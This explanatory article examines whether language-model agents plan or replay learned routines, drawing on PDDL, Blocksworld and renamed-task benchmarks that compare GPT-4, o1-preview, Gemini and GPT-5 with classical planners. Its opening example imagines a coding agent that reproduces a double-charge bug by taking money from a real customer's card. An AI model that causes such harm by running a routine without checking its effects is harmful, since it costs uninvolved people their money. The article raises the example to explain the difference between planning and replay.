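# Planning or replaying learned plans: what the difference means for AI agents and how to test it

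## What a plan, a planner and a plan template are

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions in an environment, such as a website, a file system or a game. In most current agents, a large language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, chooses each action, either by planning or by replay. In planning, the agent chooses actions using a representation of what they would bring about, so its choice changes when the goal or the actions' effects change. In replay, the agent produces a sequence it learned from earlier tasks because the present task resembles them, without working out what the sequence will do this time.

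Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in an online shop that charges customers twice when they click the payment button twice. An agent that plans might read the code, find that the second click sends a new payment request before the first has finished, and compare remedies. Greying out the button would stop the second click but not a browser that resends the request by itself, so the agent makes the server refuse a second payment for the same order. An agent that replays might follow a routine that has fixed many earlier bugs: find the bug, reproduce it, patch it, test it. A reusable sequence like this, with slots for the details of the task, is a plan template. Both agents may well submit the same patch. But if the shop's test system charges real cards, reproducing the bug takes money from a customer, and only an agent that works out the effect of that step has a reason to skip it.

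### Planning tasks and valid plans

Automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to find action sequences, has exact definitions of these ideas. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning task as ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and G the set of states that meet the goal. γ is the transition model, which takes a state and an action and gives the state that follows. It gives no state if the action is not applicable in the current one.

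A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is executable if each action is applicable in the state produced by the previous actions, and valid if it is executable and its last state belongs to G. A plan therefore fails if even one action is inapplicable or if it ends outside G. Some tasks have no valid plan. When a task has several, any valid plan is enough for satisficing planning, while optimal planning requires one with the fewest actions or, if actions are weighted, the lowest total weight.

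These definitions assume that each action has one certain outcome, that the agent knows the whole state and that only the agent changes the world. These assumptions give researchers an exact standard of correctness, but a web page or a shared code base often violates all of them.

Listing every state is impractical for all but tiny tasks, since twenty true-or-false facts already allow more than a million combinations. Researchers therefore describe tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard formal language for this since 1998. A PDDL description has a domain file, which defines the kinds of object, the properties and relations they can have, and the actions. It also has a task file, which lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives an example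 with trucks and packages. The domain file includes the rule that a truck can drive between connected cities, and the task file specifies that a particular truck is in Paris and that its package must get to London.

Each action in PDDL has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The transition model follows from these. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, then

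γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) contains the facts that a makes false and add(a) those it makes true. If the preconditions do not hold, γ(s, a) is undefined.

### Blocksworld

The usual teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. It has little practical importance, but Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, note that planning researchers have used it more than any other example since the 1960s, because it is clear and simple. Much of the evidence about planning in language models comes from it as well. A block is clear when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. The hand holds one block at a time and has four actions, given here as Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, encode them:

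| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | holding x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty |
| Put down x | holding x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | holding x |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty |

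Suppose that block A sits on B, B sits on C, and C stands on the table. The goal is that A is on the table and B is still on C. At the start, A is the only clear block and it is not on the table, so "unstack A from B" is the only applicable action. After this action, the hand holds A, B is clear, and B is still on C. The hand can now either put A down or stack it back on B. Putting A down places it on the table, so both parts of the goal hold. The plan has two steps, and no shorter plan exists because the only possible first step leaves A in the hand.

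### Checking a plan and searching for one

A validator is a program that carries out this kind of check. The standard one is VAL, described by Howey, Long and Fox (2004). They first built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans from the competing programs. For a simple plan like the one above, a validator starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then tests the goal after the last action. It accepts the two-step plan but rejects "pick up A, put down A" at the first step, because A sits on B and picking up works only for blocks on the table, even though a reader would know what was meant. VAL can also report where a plan went wrong and suggest a repair, a feature its developers added for people planning space operations.

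A validator takes only the task and the plan as input. It gives the same verdict whether the agent derived the plan step by step or recalled it from memory, so it can establish that the plan works but not how the agent produced it.

A classical planner is a program that finds a plan from the PDDL description. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) presents one that searches forward from the starting state. It generates the states that the applicable actions lead to and continues from whichever state has the lowest estimated distance to the goal, until it reaches the goal. This quick estimate is called a heuristic. *The FF Planning System* (2011) uses a simple one, which estimates how many actions would remain if actions never made anything false. In the three-block problem, once A is in the hand, the estimate is zero for the state with A on the table and two for the state with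 A back on B, so the planner puts A on the table.

Helmert's example is a postal service that moves parcels by car within cities and by truck between them. A person would first settle on the outline (car, then truck, then car) and then work out the routes. The heuristic in Fast Downward exploits the same structure. The planner derives this outline, which looks like a plan template, from the rules about which vehicle can go where, so it would no longer produce the outline if the truck were removed from the task file. A classical planner is the clearest case of planning because it depends on the transition model in this way.

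### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers usually run it in a loop that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model first writes a thought, which interprets the situation and sets the next step but changes nothing outside the model. It then writes an action, such as a command to search a folder, and the environment returns an observation, such as the list of files found. As *SemaClaw* (2026) explains, the observation is added to the text the model reads before its next thought, so the model can change course after a surprising result without human help.

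The software that runs this loop is called the harness. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, the harness calls the model, handles its requests to use tools, and controls when the loop stops. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for all the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of state and resumes interrupted work. Under either definition, an agent's behavior depends on the harness as well as the model. For example, if the harness drops old observations, even a capable model can lack the facts it needs to predict the effects of its next action.

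A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's thoughts, actions and observations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation is in the database. Trajectories contain far more evidence than outcomes about how an agent reached its goal. The thoughts call for some caution, though, because a model's written rationale need not reflect the computation behind its answer, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out.

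Many recent agents run on reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This lets a model do in text what a planner does in memory: propose a step, write down the state it would produce, detect a violated precondition and back up. Prompting an ordinary model to track states this way helped little. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 solved 214 of 600 tasks when given a worked Blocksworld example that spelled out the state before and after every action, and 206 when given a plain example. Training made a much larger difference. On a harder set of 360 tasks from eight domains, Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 solved 20 and its successor GPT-5 solved 205. They think the improvement likely came from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning.

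### Memorised answers and memorised routines

Language models learn from text that is full of solved tasks, such as bug reports with their patches and planning problems with their plans. Developers then often train them further on agent runs. Hugging Face explains that during this training, the harness runs many loops in parallel and feeds the results back to update the model. If the same order of steps succeeds on thousands of training tasks, the updates make the model more likely to use that order on similar tasks, even if it hasn't worked out why the order succeeds. Training can leave plan templates in a model this way, and some researchers have suspected that language models have little besides such templates.

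A model may retain an answer or a routine. A memorised answer is the stored solution to one task. Models can memorise answers when there is contamination, meaning that the training data contains test tasks or their solutions. A planning test can then measure memory instead of planning. Researchers usually guard against this by making new tasks. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 for each of their eight domains, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave the objects in three well-known domains random names, so that an aeroplane became "air_4f77ec".

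A memorised routine is a procedure for a whole kind of task, so testing a model on new tasks of that kind does not reveal that it is using one. In Blocksworld, one such routine is to move every block to the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) shows that this works for every solvable task in the standard version and takes at most two moves per block. (A "move" here covers two of the four actions above, one to lift a block and one to set it down.) Finding a shortest plan, however, is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is fast in every case. A model that has learned the routine can therefore solve new Blocksworld tasks without any search. Corrêa and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models often followed this strategy in their written reasoning, even when part of the required tower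 was already standing.

In older experiments, GPT-3 learned only part of a routine for solving Blocksworld tasks. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 solved tasks and tested it on 600 others. It solved 122, while the original GPT-3, given one example, had solved 6. The test tasks were not among the training tasks, so stored answers are unlikely to explain the gain. But the model had not learned the complete routine, or it would have solved all 600.

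One of their GPT-4 transcripts shows how using a template can go wrong. The prompt contained a solved example in which B sat on C and the goal was C on B. The solution was to unstack B from C, put down B, pick up C, and stack C on B. In the new task, A sat on B, D sat on C, and the goal was C on A. GPT-4 answered with the same four types of action in the same order: unstack A from B, put down A, pick up C, stack C on A. The third step is illegal because D is still on C. The correct plan uses the same sequence of action types but unstacks and puts down D instead of A. So the template suited the task, but GPT-4 filled its first slot with the wrong block. Filling it correctly requires some account of which block is in the way. This template came from the prompt rather than from training, and a single transcript cannot show what happened inside the model, but we would expect this pattern from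 replay.

A routine can also produce a plan that works but contains unnecessary steps. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes a GPT-4 plan that takes six steps when four would be enough, because it moves the red block to the table before building on it, although the block could have stayed where it was. The plan is valid and counts as a full success under satisficing rules. That is reasonable for many purposes, since routines are quick, people rely on them constantly, and some agent systems deliberately store plans for reuse.

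The routine can fail when a condition it depends on no longer holds. In the three-block problem, it takes six steps, which is wasteful but valid: unstack A, put it down, unstack B, put it down, pick B up again and stack it on C. Suppose the table has room for only two blocks. The two-step plan still works, since only A and C ever stand on the table. The routine fails at its fourth step, putting B on the table, because A and C already fill it.

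## How planning differs from replay in principle

When an agent that plans and one that replays a learned plan submit the same plan, they still differ in what they would have done if the task had been different. Philosophers call this kind of claim a counterfactual because it concerns a situation that did not occur.

Suppose an agent produces a valid plan for a task with a given starting state, transition model and goal, and then one of these three changes while the other two stay the same. If the plan is still valid, the agent can keep it. If it is no longer valid, an agent that plans will look for another plan or conclude that there is none, while an agent that replays will tend to produce the original plan again, perhaps with different names filled in. Psychologists make a similar distinction between goal-directed and habitual action.

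The comparison is fair only if the agent can find out what has changed. In the online shop, planning could not stop an agent from charging a customer if nothing in the code or settings showed that the test system used real cards.

### Four signs of planning

The three-block problem can show what to look for. Block A starts on block B, which sits on block C, and the agent only has to unstack A and put it down.

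Suppose the goal changes to B on A. The old plan is only the first half of a solution, and the agent must then unstack B from C and stack it on A. If it stops once A is on the table, it is not sensitive to the goal. Sensitivity to the goal is easy to test for, but it is weak evidence of planning, because a learned routine can take the goal as an input. A routine such as "build whatever towers the goal describes" produces different actions for different goals without any search. Adapting to a new starting state is weak evidence for the same reason, since it often requires only putting new names in a template.

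Sensitivity to the transition model is stronger evidence. Most of a model's training tasks in a given domain follow the same rules, so a routine can depend on a rule that appears nowhere in it. For example, if the table has room for only a few blocks, "put down" has an extra precondition that the table must have a free place. *Blocks World Planning* (2011), an exercise from the University of Texas at Austin, asks students to add this limit to a domain description and then find how many steps an example takes when the table has room for four blocks and when it has room for three. A program that searches for plans needs only this one rule changed, and its search then accounts for the limit.

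A rule change can reveal that an agent is following a fixed routine only if the routine fails under the new rule. Gupta and Nau also consider blocks of different sizes, where a large block cannot sit on a smaller one. An agent that always puts every block on the table and then builds the towers would still succeed, because a block of any size can stand on the table, so this change would not reveal its routine.

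A third sign of planning is that the agent combines known steps in new ways. Sussman's anomaly, a standard example in planning research, shows why this can be difficult. Block C sits on block A, block B stands alone on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Achieving one half of the goal and then the other fails in either order. If the agent first clears A and stacks it on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it first stacks B on C, it has to take B off again to get at A. The plan that works interleaves the two halves by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. An agent that knows only how to achieve each half separately has to work out which steps would undo others. The anomaly is now a poor test because its solution appears in many textbooks, but researchers can construct less familiar tasks with the same property.

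The last sign is that the agent recognises when no plan exists. An agent that relies on resemblance to earlier tasks can always find some sequence to try, but ruling out every sequence requires knowing what the actions can and cannot achieve. Suppose the goal in the three-block problem is A on C, and the table has only two places. B has to leave C, but once A is on the table, B can go only on top of A, which then cannot move. Gupta and Nau explain that on a two-place table, blocks can only pass back and forth between two stacks. From this start, only four arrangements are possible, and A is on C in none of them. With a larger table, the same goal takes six steps. An agent that rejects the task with both tables may just be cautious, but one that solves it with the larger table and rejects it with the smaller one has responded to the limit on table space.

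### The claim that language models only retrieve

The best-known argument that language models do not plan comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist whose group ran the early Blocksworld tests of GPT-3 and GPT-4. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls what language models do "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model rebuilds an answer word by word from patterns in its training text. It mixes pieces from many sources and often cannot reproduce any of them exactly, so the answer can be new even though the model has not worked anything out.

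If he is right, an unfamiliar action sequence is evidence of planning only when its steps interfere with one another, as in Sussman's anomaly, so that most ways of mixing them would fail.

Kambhampati gives several reasons for his view. Planning often requires a computationally hard search, and he sees nothing in how language models are trained or used that would produce one. GPT-4's success rate also fell sharply when his group disguised the names of actions and objects, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner. When his group had models verify their own plans, performance got worse, because the models accepted bad plans and rejected good ones.

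Kambhampati also offers an explanation for papers that report success. Planning takes knowledge of the domain, such as what the actions do and what the usual recipes are, and the ability to assemble this knowledge into a sequence whose steps do not interfere with each other. A model can write a sensible outline for a wedding with the knowledge alone, and readers who never try to follow the outline may take it for a working plan. In other studies, a person who knows the answer prompts the model again and again until the plan is right, so the person does the assembling. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's reactions.

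The point about knowledge and assembly holds up well, and it applies to any agent that submits a plausible outline. The argument from training is weaker, because training a network to continue text determines what it is rewarded for but not how it computes the continuation. A network that keeps track of where the blocks are will predict the next line of a correct solution better than one that does not. Kambhampati was also writing about models that answered more or less directly, before reasoning models made their large gains on new planning tasks.

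He anticipates part of this reply, arguing that if further training on solved problems improves a model's plans, it has only turned planning into retrieval from memory. That fairly describes a model that has stored answers, but training can also teach a procedure. For example, *System-1.x* (2024) trained a planner for Blocksworld on written records of A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising states first. The records included some invalid states so that the model could learn from mistakes. A model that has learned to search may retrieve the method from memory, but to use it, the model still has to consider the states of the current task. If its plans change correctly with the goal and the rules, it is planning under the counterfactual definition, wherever it learned to do so.

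Retrieval and search can work together in one system. *System-1.x* pairs a slow planner that searches with a fast one. It scores the difficulty of each part of a task, which in Blocksworld means one point for every block out of position and another if that block is not on the table. Classical planners that reuse old plans also combine memory and search. Kambhampati recommends a mixed design he calls LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes plans and a separate program that encodes the rules checks them and sends back criticism until one passes. The system as a whole plans even if the language model only retrieves. If the rules change, the checker will reject outdated plans, but the system will find a new one only if the model eventually proposes it.

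### Templates, hierarchies and general routines

Many agents fall between pure planning and pure replay. An agent that fills in a template needs some representation of the current state, as the GPT-4 transcript with the wrong block showed. But it still takes the order of the steps from memory, so it will fail if a new rule requires a different order.

In hierarchical decomposition, an agent splits a task into subtasks and keeps splitting these until it reaches single actions. It may take the upper levels from memory and work out the lower ones. A coding agent might always follow the same remembered steps of finding, reproducing, patching and testing, but work out how to reproduce a particular payment bug without charging a real card. Such an agent copes with changes that affect only how it carries out a step, but does badly when a change makes the step itself a mistake, for instance when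 there is no safe way to reproduce the bug.

An agent that can plan may still reuse plans. *PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), lists reusability across similar tasks as a typical property of planning, along with representing states and reasoning about outcomes. Someone who has worked out a good route to the office has no reason to do so again every morning. Planning and replay lead to different behavior when a bridge on the route closes, because someone who knows why the route worked will look for another, while someone who has only learned the turns will still drive to the bridge.

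The hardest case is a general routine that always works, such as clearing every block onto the table and then building. Here are its six steps in the three-block problem:

| Step | Action | Blocks standing on the table afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B | C |
| 2 | Put down A | A, C |
| 3 | Unstack B from C | A, C |
| 4 | Put down B | A, B, C |
| 5 | Pick up B | A, C |
| 6 | Stack B on C | A, C |

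The goal already holds after step 2, so a two-place table, which rules out step 4, defeats the routine but not the two-step plan.

On standard tasks, this routine looks much like planning. Its actions depend on the goal and the starting state, and it can produce long sequences that appear nowhere in the training data. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) notes that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. The routine therefore still works on larger tasks, but it fails when table space is limited.

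An agent could pass even this test by following a different routine. Gupta and Nau give one that works whenever the table has at least three places and enough room for the starting arrangement and the goal. It moves all the blocks onto two temporary stacks, then shifts blocks between them to dig out each block when it is next to be placed in a goal tower. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on a version of Blocksworld with room for only three stacks, so an agent cannot lay out more than three blocks separately on the table. But the blocks always start in two alphabetical stacks and have to end up interleaved in a single stack, so a routine for that one pattern would solve the task at every size.

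### Why a short plan is better evidence than a valid one

The general routine finds a valid plan quickly, but often not a shortest one. Gupta and Nau traced the difficulty of finding shortest plans to what they call deadlocks. Suppose block A is on C and block B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Each block occupies the other's destination, so the planner has to put one of them on the table first.

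An agent can break a single deadlock of this kind by moving either block. In larger tasks, one block can belong to several deadlocks, and the agent has to break all of them with as few extra moves as possible. Gupta and Nau prove that this is NP-hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve a known hard problem, removing the fewest links from a graph so that no loops remain. Always choosing the move that breaks the most deadlocks can produce a longer plan than necessary. In one of their examples, one possible first move breaks three deadlocks and each alternative breaks two, but every plan that includes the move that breaks three takes at least 16 moves, while some plans without it take 15. When a task has no deadlocks, a simple method that always moves some block straight to its final place quickly finds a shortest plan.

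An agent that regularly finds shortest plans for large tasks with many overlapping deadlocks is therefore unlikely to be using a simple routine. The evidence is weaker for small tasks, where a routine may find a shortest plan by luck. Near-optimal methods are a better baseline than the wasteful routine. Gupta and Nau's simple method, which chooses arbitrarily at each deadlock, never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves, and *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) measured how good the plans from such methods are on average. An agent should do clearly better than these methods before researchers credit it with search. Slaney and Thiébaux provide a program that finds shortest plans for up to about 150 blocks, so researchers can test agents against it on tasks far larger than those in most language-model tests.

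### Could an agent have stored every plan?

All four signs concern behavior, and in principle a large enough memory could imitate any finite amount of behavior. The philosopher Ned Block made this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would respond sensibly to anything a person might type. Block still thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence belonged to the people who wrote the conversations. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

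An agent could have a table that stores a plan for every combination of start, rules and goal. It would give the right answer whenever any of these changed, without working out the consequences of any action. Correct behavior after such changes is therefore strong evidence of planning, but does not prove it.

How seriously to take this possibility depends on the size of the table. A Blocksworld arrangement is a set of stacks, each with its blocks in a definite order. Three blocks have 13 arrangements: six with one stack, six with a stack of two beside a single block, and one with every block on the table. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), in *Number of "sets of lists"*, gives the totals for larger numbers. Squaring them gives the number of pairs of a starting arrangement and a fully specified goal:

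| Blocks | Arrangements | Start–goal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 169 |
| 5 | 501 | about 250,000 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | about 3.5 thousand million million |

At a hundred bytes per plan, a table for five blocks would take up 25 megabytes. For ten blocks, it would take up about 350,000 terabytes, far more than any language model contains.

An agent could shrink the table by ignoring the names of the blocks. Unstacking A from B and unstacking D from E are the same task apart from the letters, so one entry with slots for the block names can cover both. That leaves only about 2,100 different tasks with five blocks and nearly a billion with ten. The ten-block table would now fit on a laptop, although someone would still have to supply all the plans. With fifteen blocks, more than three quadrillion tasks remain.

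A test with few blocks can therefore run out of new tasks. The dataset in *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) has 40,000 samples with three to seven blocks, and according to its description, the simpler combinations become exhausted. Three blocks allow only 169 pairs of start and goal arrangements, so a model trained on such a dataset could have seen them all. If a model has seen a million random ten-block tasks, the chance that a new random one is among them is about one in 3.5 billion, or about one in a thousand if tasks that differ only in their names count as the same. Researchers can draw such tasks with a program by Slaney and Thiébaux that gives every arrangement an equal chance.

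When tasks are larger, an agent can't store all the answers, but it can still store a routine that produces them. The routine of clearing everything onto the table solves every ten-block task in at most 20 moves and takes only a short paragraph to describe. A test of planning therefore needs too many possible tasks for the agent to have stored the answers, as well as changes to the goals and rules that break the routines the agent is likely to have learned.

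### Why the verdict comes in degrees

Block expected critics to object that the machine would be too large to build. He estimated that an hour's conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his argument only required the machine to be logically possible. Logical possibility is enough for a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, but anyone testing a real agent also wants to know how likely such a machine is.

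In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that passing a conversation test does not logically prove intelligence, but argues that it can provide statistical proof, given very weak assumptions about what could physically exist. His later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), calculates that a machine that only replays memorised responses, if it had to obey the laws of physics, could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. He summarised this result in the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

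The same reasoning partly applies to planning tests. Suppose an agent relying on replay would have an even chance of succeeding on each of twenty changed tasks, independently of the others. Its chance of succeeding on all twenty would be less than one in a million. But this calculation assumes an even chance, and no one can know the real chance without knowing which routines the agent has. If it has a routine for limited tables, its chance on every limited-table task may be close to one. Success on a thousand more of those tasks would then add almost no evidence of planning, and success on a different kind of change would add much more.

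Block suggested that a practical version of his machine would be a hybrid of a modest number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" to reduce the load on memory. An agent with many templates and a few general routines is such a hybrid. Shieber's calculation does not rule out this kind of agent, because its memory need not grow with the number of tasks it can solve.

Failures are ambiguous too. An agent that tries to put a third block on a two-place table may be replaying a routine, or it may have tried to plan and lost track of how many blocks were there. A single failure shows only that the agent did not plan correctly on that occasion. Replay becomes a more likely explanation if, on task after task, the agent fails at exactly the step where the old routine would break.

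An agent may also adjust to some changes in a task but not others. It might adapt to every new goal and to a smaller table, yet overlook a rule that heavy blocks cannot sit on light ones. Calling it simply a planner or a replayer would hide how often it responds correctly to each kind of change, which is what matters to its users.

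## Tests with renamed planning problems

A classical planner ignores what the names in a planning task mean. If someone changed "pick up" to "attack" throughout the Blocksworld description, the planner would find the same plan, because it uses only the preconditions and effects. A language model may use the names as well. Its training text contains many sentences in which people pick things up and put them down, so it could guess a plausible next step from the words alone.

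Obfuscation measures how much a model depends on such cues. Researchers replace the names of actions, properties and objects with misleading or random ones, leave the structure of the task unchanged, and compare the scores. If a model solves fewer of the renamed tasks, familiar words were helping it with the original ones. Valmeekam and colleagues note that Drew McDermott introduced renamed tasks to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners worked in any domain.

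Here is the action "pick up" in plain Blocksworld and in two renamed versions:

| | Plain names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up x | attack x | 1jpkithdyjmlikck x |
| Preconditions | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | province x, planet x, harmony | aqcjuuehivl8auwt x, 51nbwlachmfartjn x, 3covmuy4yrjthijd |
| Makes true | holding x | pain x | gk5asm3f7u1fekpj x |
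| Makes false | all three preconditions | all three preconditions | all three preconditions |

With misleading names, "x is on y" becomes "x craves y", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "put down" becomes "succumb". The three-block problem starts with "A craves B", "B craves C", "planet C", "province A" and "harmony". The goal is "planet A" and "B craves C", and the two-step plan is "feast A from B, succumb A". Anyone with all the rules can derive this plan, but the ordinary meanings of "feast" and "succumb" don't indicate that one follows the other.

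### GPT-4 on PlanBench

PlanBench is a collection of about 26,250 prompts that Valmeekam and colleagues built to test whether language models can plan and reason about the effects of actions. It covers Blocksworld and a delivery domain called Logistics, each with plain and renamed versions. The Blocksworld part has 600 tasks with three to five blocks. Researchers call its renamed version Mystery Blocksworld.

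In the companion study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 these tasks with several kinds of prompt. The table shows how many of the 600 it solved:

| Prompt | Plain | Misleading | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences, one solved example | 206 (34.3%) | 26 (4.3%) | 12 (2%) |
| Ordinary sentences, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary sentences, one example with every state written out | 214 | 54 | – |
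| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | – |

Scores fall steeply with every prompt, so the wording of one prompt does not explain the drop. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's successes on plain tasks probably came from "pattern matching rather than reasoning", since reasoning should still work when the names change. In the third row, though, writing out the states made almost no difference with plain names but doubled the score with misleading ones, so GPT-4 could make some use of the rules when it had few other cues.

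Two further experiments show how much the familiar words helped GPT-4. In the first, the researchers gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a rough plan and repairs its flaws. On plain tasks, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from an empty one, so GPT-4's plans were a useful start even though they were often wrong. On tasks with misleading names, LPG needed 16.1 steps from GPT-4's plan, slightly more than from an empty one. In the second experiment, the validator VAL reported the errors in GPT-4's plans and GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times. It eventually solved 41 of 50 plain tasks that it had failed at first, but only 5 of 50 renamed ones.

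Renaming removes cues that a model learned in training, but the model can still use a solved example in the prompt as a template. In one transcript with random names, GPT-4 copied the order of actions from the solved example and filled in the wrong blocks, as it had with plain names.

PlanBench has seven kinds of test besides finding a plan. One gives the model a state and a sequence of actions and asks for the resulting state, which directly tests whether it can apply the transition model. On plain Blocksworld, GPT-4 got 191 of 600 right (31.8%), according to Valmeekam and colleagues. It solved 461 of 600 in another test where copying was enough, because the prompt contained a solved task and then the same task with the parts of its goal in a different order. These results fit replay better than planning, and they don't depend on renaming.

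### The first reasoning model

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within a week in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). Of the ordinary language models they had tried until then, the best solved 62.6% of the plain Blocksworld tasks, and none of these models reached 5% when the tasks used misleading names.

| Blocksworld test | Tasks | Solved by o1-preview |
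|---|---|---|
| Plain names, 3–5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| Misleading names, 3–5 blocks | 600 | 52.8% |
| Random names, 3–5 blocks | 600 | 37.3% |
| Plain names, 6–20 blocks, plans of at least 20 steps | 110 | 23.6% |

The misleading names had been public for some time, so o1-preview might have been trained on them. The researchers replaced them with newly generated random strings. Earlier models had scored zero on problems with random names. The researchers also switched to a prompt that gave the complete rules in PDDL, so the gap between 52.8% and 37.3% may reflect the new format as well as the new names.

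Kambhampati and his two co-authors still described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but they made a concession for o1, calling it an "approximate reasoner". Even so, o1-preview solved fewer than half as many problems when the names were random.

The longer tasks in the last row have plain names and any valid plan counted, so neither renaming nor the difficulty of finding shortest plans explains that result. Clearing every block onto the table and then building would have solved all 110 tasks in at most 80 steps each. Evidently o1-preview either did not try this routine or could not carry it out reliably. The researchers suspected a limit on how much the model could write before answering, because its reasoning stopped getting longer as the tasks got harder. Such a limit may explain some of the failures.

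o1-preview also took longer on renamed tasks. It averaged 40 seconds with plain names, 83 with misleading ones and 111 with random ones. Fast Downward solved every task in about a quarter of a second. A hundred tasks cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, while running Fast Downward on a personal computer cost almost nothing.

### Newer models on 360 new tasks

The 600 PlanBench tasks are small and have been public for years. Corrêa and colleagues designed a harder test with new tasks, and the 2026 version of their study includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test's eight domains come from the 2023 International Planning Competition, and some of the 45 tasks in each are very large. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

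Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked each plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a standard baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. In the renamed version, random strings replaced every action, property and object name.

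| Solver | Plain (of 360) | Renamed (of 360) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | none |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners when the names were plain, and came within three tasks of the best planner when they were random. This rules out the strongest version of the claim that language models depend on familiar words. That version had seemed reasonable when GPT-4 dropped from 206 solved tasks to 12 after renaming.

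A model's score on plain tasks is a poor predictor of its score on renamed tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved almost the same number of plain tasks, but when the names changed, DeepSeek-R1's total fell by more than three times as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Small differences in these totals mean little, because each model attempted each task only once. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 plain Blocksworld tasks and 39 renamed ones, though random names are unlikely to have helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks out of 245 may therefore be partly chance, but the losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are too large to be explained by chance.

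These results are from early 2026, and newer models have come out since. The renaming studies published in autumn 2026 tested models older than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they don't show whether the remaining gap has closed.

Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps in Miconic, a domain in which an elevator takes passengers to their floors. Writing such a plan requires tracking the state without error for hundreds of actions, which earlier models could not do. But a long plan isn't necessarily hard to find. An elevator that serves one passenger at a time needs up to four actions for each: go to the passenger, let them in, go to their floor and let them out. With 470 passengers, the largest number in the test, repeating these actions takes up to 1,880 steps.

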